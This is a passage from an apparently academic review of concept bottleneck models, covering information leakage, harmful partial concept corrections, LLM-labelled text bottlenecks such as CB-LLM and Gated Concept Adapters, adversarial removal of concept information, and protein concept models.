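Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He reasons that real lists of concepts are rarely complete, so eliminating leakage would reduce accuracy, and few people would accept that loss for a cleaner explanation. He also led the work on concept embedding models, which leak by design.

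He defends leakage only if it fills that gap without interfering with corrections, and he calls this benign leakage. Each concept's representation must have a part c̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder rᵢ that doesn't. Two conditions then apply:

- Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders contain everything the input x reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
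- Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. The correctable part adds as much information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Localisation rules out a model whose unnamed units already contain what a useful concept should contribute.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, L_int, to the training loss. L_int is the error in the answer when every concept has its true value. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising L_int achieves as much sufficiency as the model allows. He has no such proof for localisation, but he hypothesises that networks prefer simple solutions, and that using the corrected values is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

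His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A bottleneck with 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int, classified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for an independently trained bottleneck without unnamed units. Both models recognised the named concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also did better when a program corrected concepts. Without L_int, several leaky designs hardly benefited from corrections. Tests on four other tasks gave similar results for designs in which the leaked information survives a correction.

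Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest output weights for each species in each model. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. Without L_int, the average was 2.0. He asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable should not consider the leaky one interpretable too.

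A reader can learn little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed units from the five largest weights. Those units probably account for most of the 25-point gain in accuracy, and the named concepts don't explain what they contribute.

The defence doesn't cover the leakage in the digit experiment. Each concept there was a single number, and setting it to its true value of 0 would erase the leaked information. If we added an unnamed unit that encodes whether the digit is odd, the model would meet both conditions and always be right, but "is a 4" and "is a 5" would explain none of its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga would reply that a model without leakage could explain no more and would be right only half the time. That is a good reason to use the leaky model, but its users would still need to know that the concepts shown to them are irrelevant, which Havasi and colleagues' completeness score of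 0 would show.

The disagreement with the critics is therefore partly about what counts as interpretable. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that information from outside the concept set makes a model less interpretable and harder to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail and that a leaky model's explanations are incomplete. But he objects to the general claim that leakage makes models less interpretable, because critics seldom define interpretability in a testable way.

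Critics also worry about safety. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on clues that may fail in new situations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but regards shortcuts as a problem with neural networks in general, so he does not try to refute it.

### When correcting one concept makes the answer worse

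L_int trains a model for the case where someone corrects every concept, but users will usually correct only a few. Suppose a model's output is its first concept value minus its second. Both true values are 0, but the model predicts 0.4 for each. The errors cancel, so the output is 0, which is correct. Correcting only the first concept changes the output to −0.4, and correcting the second as well brings it back to 0.

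In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and come as close as one likes to satisfying sufficiency, even though correcting a concept increases its average error by any amount. In their construction, a concept unit that is wrong 1% of the time misses sufficiency by only about 0.08 bits. The proof does not show that such models are common. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already written that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction helps also depends on the output layer.

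In their experiments, corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete. L_int reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Using this penalty with L_int made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller, without reducing accuracy. Ruling them out entirely would require checking that correcting a concept never increases the error, whichever others the user has already corrected. With 22 concepts, that takes about 46 million comparisons.

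## Concept bottlenecks for text classification

Few text datasets come with the concept labels needed to train a bottleneck, and a person may have to read a whole review to assign a single label. Designers therefore use language models to suggest concepts and to label texts with them.

### Concepts from GPT-4

Ludan and colleagues introduced one such design, the Text Bottleneck Model, in 2023. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), which proposes a rival method for clinical notes, a language model suggests concepts such as "service" or "food quality", and a simple classifier learns to predict the answer from them. The language model then reads the texts on which the classifier made the largest errors and suggests more concepts, and the cycle repeats.

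GPT-4 scores every text on every concept, and a linear classifier predicts the class from those scores. The design has no trained concept units that could come to represent something other than their labels, but GPT-4 might still score the food too highly in a review that sounds positive overall. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) that having to query GPT-4 several times per text limited the experiments to about 250 texts per dataset.

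*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) combined human labels with GPT-4's in a design called C³M. It added two linear layers to a pretrained language model. One computes concept values from the model's activations on the text, and the other computes the answer from those values. As in *CEBaB*, a concept can be positive, negative or unknown.

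For restaurants, the training data consisted of 1,755 *CEBaB* reviews with human labels and 2,000 Yelp reviews without concept labels. For films, the researchers used 100 reviews with human labels and 1,000 without. GPT-4 suggested further concepts, such as "waiting time" and "soundtrack", and supplied the missing labels. Tan and colleagues found that its labels matched human ones 69% to 79% of the time for restaurant concepts and 60.5% to 73% for film concepts.

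Treating GPT-4's labels as if they were as good as human ones made three of the four restaurant models less accurate. Tan and colleagues therefore trained on mixtures of two reviews. If a₁ and a₂ are the reviews' activations, c₁ and c₂ their concept labels, and y₁ and y₂ the correct answers, the mixture is

â = λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂, ĉ = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂, ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.8 and a concept's label is 1 in one review and 0 in the other, the model learns to output 0.8 for the mixture. The aim is to make the model less sensitive to individual wrong labels.

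The table gives the accuracy of the models built on RoBERTa.

| Model | Restaurants, human labels | Restaurants, all data | Films, human labels | Films, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 73.1% | 84.1% | 99.1% |
| Bottleneck | 71.0% | 69.9% | 82.3% | 98.5% |
| Bottleneck with mixing | not tested | 72.9% | not tested | 99.7% |

With mixing, the bottleneck roughly matched the ordinary model. The large improvement on films is more likely due to the 1,000 additional reviews and their ratings than to GPT-4's concept labels, which Tan and colleagues credit. The ordinary model improved by 15 points without using any concept labels.

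The best restaurant model also got 96% of the concept values right. Many reviews don't mention noise or waiting times, so a model that always chose each concept's most common value would get about 73% right. Nobody labelled the added concepts by hand, so the 96% partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

Tan and colleagues found that joint training worked better than independent or sequential training. They say this is because joint training aligns the concept values more closely with the answers. Leakage can produce the same alignment, but they did not test for leakage.

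Their model can be corrected like Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks. One customer praised a bakery but warned of a huge line at lunchtime. The model missed the warning and predicted five stars. When a person set "waiting time" to negative, the prediction changed to the correct rating of four.

### CB-LLM in five steps

Sun and colleagues wanted a bottleneck that could learn from much larger datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia descriptions in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts. With 476 concepts, a language model would have to answer about 267 million questions to label them all. The classification version of Sun and colleagues' design, CB-LLM, avoids this by measuring how similar each text is to each concept's name:

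1. ChatGPT lists typical features of each class. For negative Yelp reviews, the prompt gives four examples, including "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food", and asks for 100 more.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, produces a list E(x) for each text x and a list E(cⱼ) for each concept cⱼ. The concept's score is Sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x).
3. "Automatic concept correction" changes some scores to zero.
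4. A pretrained language model with a new layer of concept units learns to reproduce the corrected scores from the text.
5. A linear output layer learns to predict the class from the concept units, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

Before the last step, Sun and colleagues set negative concept values to zero, because a negative value could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

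The embedding model needs to process each text and each concept name only once. Scoring all of DBpedia with it took 1.7 hours, while Llama 3 8B took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 DBpedia texts.

### The answer inside the training target

The correction step uses the correct class of each training text. The target for concept j is

Tⱼ(x) = Sⱼ(x) if Sⱼ(x) > 0 and ChatGPT listed concept j under the correct class of x, and 0 otherwise.

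Suppose a football club sells shares to the public for the first time, and a news article about the sale has the label "sports". AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes, has such a label, and ChatGPT listed "initial public offerings (IPOs)" under business. With invented similarity scores, the targets would be:

| Concept | Listed under | Similarity | Target if labelled sports | Target if labelled business |
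|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial public offerings | business | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Company earnings | business | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Team rankings | sports | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fan reactions | sports | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The article is about an initial public offering, but the model learns to output 0 for that concept. If the same article were labeled "business", the model would learn to output 0.6 for the initial public offering concept and 0 for both sports concepts.

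The targets reveal the correct class, because every positive entry belongs to it. Someone who knew which concept came from which list could find the class without reading the article or the concept names. They could add up the entries for each class and choose the only class with a total above zero.

The unit named "initial public offerings" therefore learns something closer to "this is a business article, and it resembles the phrase 'initial public offerings'". Training the concept layer partly trains an ordinary news classifier, so the concept values reflect an article's class as well as its resemblance to the named concept. This doesn't invalidate the accuracy figures, because the finished model predicts the class of a test article from its text alone.

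Ragkousis and Parbhoo's leakage measure would fail to detect the problem if someone used the corrected scores as the true concept values, because those scores already reveal the answer.

Sun and colleagues introduced the correction because similarity scores can be wrong. For example, "The food was awful" may score high for "delicious food" because both phrases are about food. The correction removes that mistake if the sentence comes from a negative review. It also does little harm when the concept's name already includes the class. In DBpedia, "the artist's born date" should score 0 for an athlete, even if the athlete's biography is very similar to an artist's.

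But some reviews are mixed, such as a negative one that praises the food, and the correction deletes accurate labels from them. Sun and colleagues could have kept these labels by having a language model check only the doubtful scores, though this would have taken some extra computation.

The published explanations for randomly chosen test texts suggest that the units often respond to the class more than to their own concepts. One AG News article is about why the investor Carl Icahn is interested in a drug company already valued at $4.3 billion. The second-strongest explanation for the model's answer is "initial public offerings (IPOs)", and the fourth is "financial literacy and education programs". The explanations for a review by a customer who enjoyed the sushi at a restaurant near a cinema include "responsive concierge service" and "engaging podcasts". Those for a sentence praising a film's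 wit and humour include "stylish and unique costumes".

All of these concepts come from the right class's list, but the texts don't mention them. The correction may not be the only cause, because the similarity scores are crude and Sun and colleagues don't show explanations from an uncorrected model for comparison.

The units also capture more than the class label. The texts that most strongly activate "human rights violations and advocacy" include reports on the Abu Ghraib prison scandal and a retrial over murders in the Gujarat riots. A unit that only detected world news would not be expected to respond more strongly to these articles than to other world news.

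### Accuracy with and without the correction

SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and both SST2 and the Yelp dataset label text as positive or negative. Sun and colleagues compared CB-LLM with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and with their own re-implementation of the two designs from 2023.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
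| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Re-implementation of the 2023 designs | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

Without the correction, CB-LLM was on average 3.8 points less accurate than ordinary RoBERTa, which has no bottleneck. The correction reduced this gap to 0.2 points. It helped least on DBpedia, where the uncorrected model was already within a point of RoBERTa.

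Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected model significantly outperforms the earlier designs, but their results support this only for the versions built on GPT-2. In those versions, uncorrected CB-LLM was ahead on all four datasets, by between half a point on DBpedia and 13.5 points on SST2. With RoBERTa, the uncorrected model did worse than the re-implementation on SST2, Yelp and DBpedia and was only 0.4 points better on AG News.

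The re-implementation also provides little evidence about the original designs, because it combines the two into one model, replaces GPT-4 with Llama 3 8B and uses concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. It did very well on Yelp with such a small share of the labels, which supports having a language model read the texts.

With RoBERTa, the corrected version of CB-LLM is 1 to 5 points more accurate than the uncorrected version, but its concept values depend on the class. The uncorrected values don't have this flaw, but their names still need checking.

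### What the human ratings can show

Sun and colleagues asked online workers whether a concept's name fitted the five texts that activated its unit most strongly. Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 |
| Comparison | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 |

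The paper's main text describes the comparison as the re-implementation of the 2023 designs, but the appendix describes it as a baseline with randomly chosen texts. The survey's sample question fits the appendix better, because the rival model in it explains a negative prediction by "excellent odor removal" and "competitive interest rates". If the comparison was random, the ratings show that CB-LLM's concept names were better than chance on three datasets and no better on SST2, but not how they compare with those of the earlier designs.

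The sample was also small and favourable. Workers rated 20 of the 1,148 concepts, five per dataset, and Sun and colleagues chose those with the highest activations. Three workers judged each concept, so each number in the table is based on 15 ratings.

Even a large survey of this kind could not have revealed the effect of the correction, which sets a concept to zero for texts outside its class. The texts that activate a unit most will therefore usually come from the right class. Workers judging "initial public offerings" might see five business articles about new share listings and agree that the name fits. They would never see the football club's article, for which the unit has learned to output 0. Testing for missed concepts would require texts that contain the concept but belong to another class.

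In another task, workers compared two sets of explanations for the same text and preferred CB-LLM's half of the time. Sun and colleagues call this a test of "contribution faithfulness", but the workers could judge only whether the explanations seemed sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using such judgements to measure faithfulness. CB-LLM's contributions are easy to calculate. The survey needed to establish whether the names were right, and neither task included the uncorrected model.

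### Removing "overpriced"

A user can make CB-LLM ignore a concept by switching off its unit, which Sun and colleagues call "concept unlearning". They suggest removing "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier because people in different places disagree about what is expensive. In their example, a customer complains about the price but enjoys the lobster tails. Without the "overpriced" unit, the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominate, and the model's prediction changes from negative to positive.

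Across the test set, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues used BART-large-MNLI, a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another, to check whether those reviews said that something was overpriced. It strongly confirmed this for 2,162 of them, or 79%.

The test shows that the unit affects the output, but it is less clear that the unit represents only high prices. BART-large-MNLI did not strongly confirm the concept in the other 564 reviews. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often it would have found "overpriced" in negative reviews whose predictions stayed the same. The 79% would be good evidence that the unit is selective if that rate were 20%, but weak evidence if it were 70%.

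The unit may not be selective for complaints about price, because the correction sets its target to 0 for every positive review, including one that says "overpriced, but worth it". A high value therefore also gives the output layer evidence that the review is negative for other reasons, and switching off the unit removes this evidence along with the complaint about price. Researchers could test this by checking whether the unit responds to complaints about price in positive reviews.

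Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with "unappetizing food". Removing this concept changed 370 predictions, and BART-large-MNLI strongly confirmed the concept in 313 of them (85%). In one case, a customer of a taco restaurant liked the atmosphere but found the food bland and wrote "Probably won't return." Without the food concept, the model classified the review as positive. Removing a concept can thus make a classifier ignore a complaint that mattered to the customer, so a change in predictions does not show that they have become fairer.

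### Searching for a few good concepts

CB-LLM fixes its list of concepts before training. If the list lacks something important, the model has to predict the answer from the concepts it has. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, a method that keeps changing the list instead. BC-LLM typically uses about five concepts, phrased as questions such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?"

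In each step, BC-LLM drops one concept and shows a language model information from half of the training data. The language model suggests replacements and answers the new questions for each text. The other half of the data then helps decide whether to keep a suggestion. In the simplest version, if p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the bottleneck gives to the correct answers in that half with the old and the new concept, it accepts the new concept with probability

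α = min(p_new / p_old, 1)

BC-LLM always accepts a new concept that doubles the probability, and half of the time it accepts one that halves it, so the search doesn't get stuck on the first reasonable list. The final prediction combines the models from many steps, so a concept that appears in only some of these models counts as uncertain.

Having a language model suggest concepts after seeing the classifier's mistakes resembles the Text Bottleneck Model. Feng and colleagues object that such designs can show the language model only a few misclassified texts at a time, so its suggestions are far from the best possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, their own search converges to the most predictive concepts as data grows, even if the language model's suggestions are poor.

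The proof takes the language model's answers as given. If the model misreads notes about whether a patient has quit smoking, the search may still keep that question because the wrong answers help predict the outcome. The method can correct a bad choice of concept, but it can't correct a concept name that doesn't match what the model's answers actually track.

Feng and colleagues also criticise graded concept scores, such as those from sentence embeddings, because such scores can leak information about the answer. This criticism applies to CB-LLM even without the correction.

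### Gated Concept Adapters

Other designs change where the concepts appear in a language model. Bidusa and Markovitch's concept layers (2025) insert interpretable representations into the model and can use outside knowledge to select the concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) mentions concept layers and compares its own design with CB-LLM, but it does not test concept layers against CB-LLM.

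Gated Concept Adapters (GCA) attach small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module turns a token's activations into a list of concept values and multiplies every value by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for that token. The module then takes a weighted average over the tokens. To predict a class, the output layer weights the modules differently for each class and adds up their contributions. The contribution of unit j in layer ℓ to the logit of class k is

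aₖℓ × cℓⱼ × wₖⱼ

where aₖℓ is the weight of the layer, cℓⱼ the unit's value and wₖⱼ its output weight. If these are 0.5, −2 and −0.8, the contribution is +0.8. A negative value can therefore support a class, so a unit may need one name for its positive values and another for its negative ones.

The modules learn without concept labels. Penalties during training encourage each text to activate few units and discourage units from carrying the same information. The output depends on the units, as in a bottleneck, but language models suggest names for them only after training, based on the words and texts that activate each unit. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that some names are too broad, belong to the opposite sign or are misleading.

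The researchers compared the models on AG News. In one version of GCA, they trained the language model and the modules together. In the other, they trained an ordinary classifier, froze it and then added the modules. HI-Concept, a 2024 method, looks for concepts with a high impact on the output. "Purity" is how closely the concepts correspond to the classes, and "redundancy" is the average strength of the correlations between units. The last column shows how much more the probability of the predicted class fell when the researchers removed the ten units that most supported that class than when they removed ten at random.

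| Model | Accuracy | Purity | Redundancy | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.8% | | | |
| GCA, trained together | 94.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GCA, frozen classifier | 95.1% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| GCA modules without the penalties | 94.1% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| CB-LLM | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| HI-Concept | 94.7% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The accuracies are too close to show which design is best, particularly as the CB-LLM figures come from a single run. CB-LLM has by far the highest purity, which Ranjbar and colleagues treat as better, but its correction step trains each unit to respond to only one class, which should raise purity whether or not its name is accurate. Concepts that ChatGPT lists by class would be fairly pure even without the correction, and we cannot tell how much it added without results for the uncorrected model.

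The effect of removing units is also hard to interpret. Ranjbar and colleagues selected the units that contributed most to the prediction, so removing them should have a larger effect than removing random ones. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, removing units had a larger effect in the modules without penalties than in the full design (0.37 against 0.28), although the units in those modules were more redundant. The researchers accept that the test shows only that the output layer uses the units, not that each unit represents a clear concept.

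GCA lost some accuracy on harder tasks. The F1 score averaged over all emotions was 0.52 for ordinary RoBERTa, 0.46 for GCA trained together with the classifier, and 0.51 for GCA on a frozen classifier. Most of the loss from training them together was on rare emotions. For toxic comments, GCA's F1 score was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary classifier built on ModernBERT.

Ranjbar and colleagues also used the toxicity model to reduce a bias like the one Nejadgholi and colleagues found with group names. They froze the trained model and learned only a multiplier for each concept value and a small adjustment to each label's logit. Replacing one identity term in a comment with another then changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.70, and the model became worse at distinguishing toxic comments that mention an identity group from harmless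 comments that don't mention one. Nobody had to decide which concepts represented identity, so the method did not depend on the units' names being right.

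## Concept bottlenecks for generating text and proteins

A classifier for AG News chooses among four classes, but a model that writes news chooses each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. If such a model had a strict bottleneck with only the four classes as concepts (world, sports, business, and science and technology), the openings "The goalkeeper saved the" and "The tennis champion won her" would both get a 1 for sports and a 0 for everything else. Without leakage, the model would have to predict the same next token after both.

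A longer list of concepts would help, but no list of practical length covers everything that influences the next word, from grammar to the goalkeeper's name. Designers therefore add a side channel of unnamed units. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Ismail and colleagues designed for images, added one for the same reason. Training also pushes the unnamed part of these models to be at right angles to the named part. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) later proposed a way to insert a bottleneck into an already trained image generator.

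### Named and unnamed units in CB-LLM

The generation version of Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM starts from the language model Llama 3 8B. The model's activations go to two layers side by side, one with a unit for each concept and one with unnamed units. A linear output layer receives both lists and computes a logit for every token t:

logit(t) = Σ wₜⱼ cⱼ + Σ vₜₘ uₘ

Here cⱼ are the concept values, uₘ the values of the unnamed units, and w and v the output weights.

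This formula does not force the model to use its concepts. If an unnamed unit also responds to sport, training can give that unit large weights and leave the weights of the "sports" unit near zero. The "sports" unit would still respond to sports articles, but changing its value would not change the text.

Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to read the concepts from the unnamed units, and at the same time train the unnamed units to defeat it. The total loss has five terms:

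- The concept loss falls as the concept units get better at identifying the text's concept.
- The token loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token.
- The detection loss falls as the linear classifier gets better at reading the concept from the unnamed units. It trains only the classifier.
- The negative entropy loss falls as the classifier's probabilities become more equal. It trains the unnamed units and the language model beneath them.
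- A weight penalty pushes the weights w towards zero.

The negative entropy is Σ p log p, where p ranges over the classifier's probabilities for the concepts. With four concepts, it is 0 when the classifier gives one concept a probability of 100% and −1.39 when it gives each concept 25%. The classifier is used only during training.

The weight penalty partly counteracts the adversarial training. It applies to the weights of the concept units but not to those of the unnamed units, so the model can avoid the penalty by passing information about the topic through the unnamed units.

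### Steering with 2 to 14 concepts

The concepts in the main experiments were the datasets' own class labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for Yelp reviews. To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, then generated 100 tokens without a prompt. Steerability is the share of texts that a RoBERTa classifier assigned to the intended class. If the concept units had no effect, average steerability across all classes would be 1 divided by the number of classes.

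| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| With adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Adversarial training greatly improved steerability. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without it as close to random, which is fair for SST2, but the score for AG News was twice the chance rate and the score for DBpedia was almost three times the chance rate. With adversarial training, DBpedia has the lowest score, but that score is 74% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 64% for SST2.

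The next table shows how often the most active concept unit matched the text's label, and the perplexity of the text each model generated. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the original Llama 3 8B, predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, predicting each token was as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
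| Concept accuracy, without adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept accuracy, with adversarial training | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept accuracy, ordinary Llama 3 trained to classify | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Perplexity, without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, with adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

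Adversarial training hardly affected concept accuracy. Without this training, the DBpedia units identified the class of 99.3% of texts but steered only 21% of them correctly. A concept unit beside a side channel can therefore, like a probe, detect a concept without controlling the model's output.

Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar, since text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. But they also built CB-LLMs from Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Across the three language models, the CB-LLM's text had a higher perplexity than the ordinary model's in 10 of 12 comparisons, which suggests a small but fairly consistent loss of fluency. These perplexities also don't measure how well the CB-LLM predicts text written by people, as perplexity usually does.

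So few concepts can explain very little of the generated text. The "sports" unit can account for a preference for sports words, but the choice of "goalkeeper" over "pitcher" has to come from the unnamed units. Sun and colleagues note that the similarity scores from their classification version could supply finer concepts.

They also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and a user can set the other two to make the answer harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and steering succeeded 91% of the time. The training data combined two collections of conversations. If the harmful requests came mostly from one of them, a difference in style between the collections could have made detection easier.

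### What a linear classifier can miss

Even if a linear classifier can't detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, the layer may still contain information about them. Sun and colleagues, however, say their adversarial training ensures that the layer "does not contain any knowledge related to the concepts", and Gao and colleagues also describe the training as removing this information.

Suppose a model writes about sports or business and has two unnamed units, each with a value of 1 or −1. Four kinds of text are equally common:

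| Text | Unnamed units | Logit for "goal" | "match" | "profit" | "shares" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, next word "goal" | (1, 1) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports, next word "match" | (−1, −1) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Business, next word "profit" | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Business, next word "shares" | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

Each unit is positive in half the sports texts and half the business texts. The best a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do is give both topics a probability of 50% for every text, which minimizes the negative entropy loss. But the two units together determine the topic, since they are equal in sports texts and opposite in business texts. The output layer is also linear, with each logit a weighted sum of the two units, yet it can use this information and gives the correct word a probability of 96%.

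Such a model could also pass the steering test. Suppose the "sports" unit has a weight of 0.1 for both "goal" and "match". In a business text where "profit" is the likely next word, setting the unit to 100 adds 10 to the scores of both sports words, and the model chooses one of them more than 99% of the time. Setting it to 5 adds only 0.5, and "profit" keeps a probability of 94%. Yet if the "business" unit were at 0, a value of 5 would be enough to identify the topic from the concept units with 99% confidence. High steerability at 100 therefore shows that a concept unit can control the text, but not that it does so at its ordinary values.

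CB-LLM may not work like this, but the published scores can't rule it out. The test also started without a prompt, so there was no earlier text to steer the model towards another topic. Turning on the "sports" unit halfway through a business article would be a harder test.

### Evidence from attempts to hide an author's race, gender or age

Researchers have tested adversarial training more thoroughly as a way to stop classifiers from using personal characteristics. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict a characteristic of the tweet's author, such as race (estimated largely from dialect), from the network's activations, and trained the network to prevent the adversary from succeeding.

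In one test, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with exactly the same design on the same data. It was right 56% of the time. The other combinations gave similar results:

| Task and hidden characteristic | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
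| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but some remained even when the adversary could not detect it. The network is trained only against the adversary as it is at each step, so a new classifier trained from scratch may find information that the adversary missed. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversarial loss and groups of up to five adversaries sometimes helped, but none of these changes hid the characteristics completely. Elazar and Goldberg advise checking the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new texts. Sun and colleagues report no such check of CB-LLM's unnamed units.

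CB-LLM's task is harder for two reasons. Its adversary is linear, whereas Elazar and Goldberg's had a hidden layer and could detect some non-linear patterns. The concepts also help predict the next token, so reducing the token loss favors keeping concept information in the unnamed units. When Elazar and Goldberg made sentiment and race strongly related in the training data, the new classifier's accuracy after adversarial training was 61% instead of 56%.

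Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why a relation of this kind causes problems. They prove that a probe for a concept can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removal guided by such a probe can leave the concept in place, damage useful information, or both. They add that this undermines amnesic probing, the method Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, because a model may perform worse after losing more than the named concept.

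More recent work tries to remove information that non-linear classifiers can recover. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that such classifiers could still partly recover personal characteristics after earlier methods had supposedly removed them, including methods that retrain the language model. Their method gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that also captures non-linear relations, but this somewhat lowers performance on the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brought probe performance close to chance in some settings, and its removal was stronger when it kept fewer dimensions. These methods make progress, but more thorough removal tends to lose more of the other information.

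*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that a representation can lose a concept completely and keep everything else if the rest is statistically independent of the concept. Small departures from independence did little harm in the paper's simulation.

I doubt that topics in ordinary text come close to meeting this condition. The unnamed units have to encode that a sentence mentions a goalkeeper for the model to continue it, and the topic of sport can be guessed from that information. Removing all topic information from those units would also remove the difference between "goalkeeper" and "shareholder". A more realistic aim is to measure how much of each logit comes from the named concepts at their ordinary values.

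### Proteins: concepts with a formula

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to fill in missing letters in these strings. They built models with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), all with the same 718 concepts. Fourteen of the concepts are properties that a program can calculate from the string, such as aromaticity, the share of letters that are F, W or Y. A chain of 20 amino acids with two of these letters has an aromaticity of 0.10, and changing one of the other 18 letters to W raises it to 0.15. The remaining 704 concepts are database annotations, such as the protein's function or the species it comes from.

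The model predicts a value ĉᵢ for each concept from a summary of the whole chain and multiplies it by a learned pair of numbers eᵢ:

zᵢ = ĉᵢ × eᵢ

The vector eᵢ is the same for every input, unlike the vectors in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' concept embedding models, so zᵢ carries only the concept value. A second network computes an unnamed part for each missing letter, and a linear layer predicts the letter from both parts. The researchers used independent training to reduce leakage.

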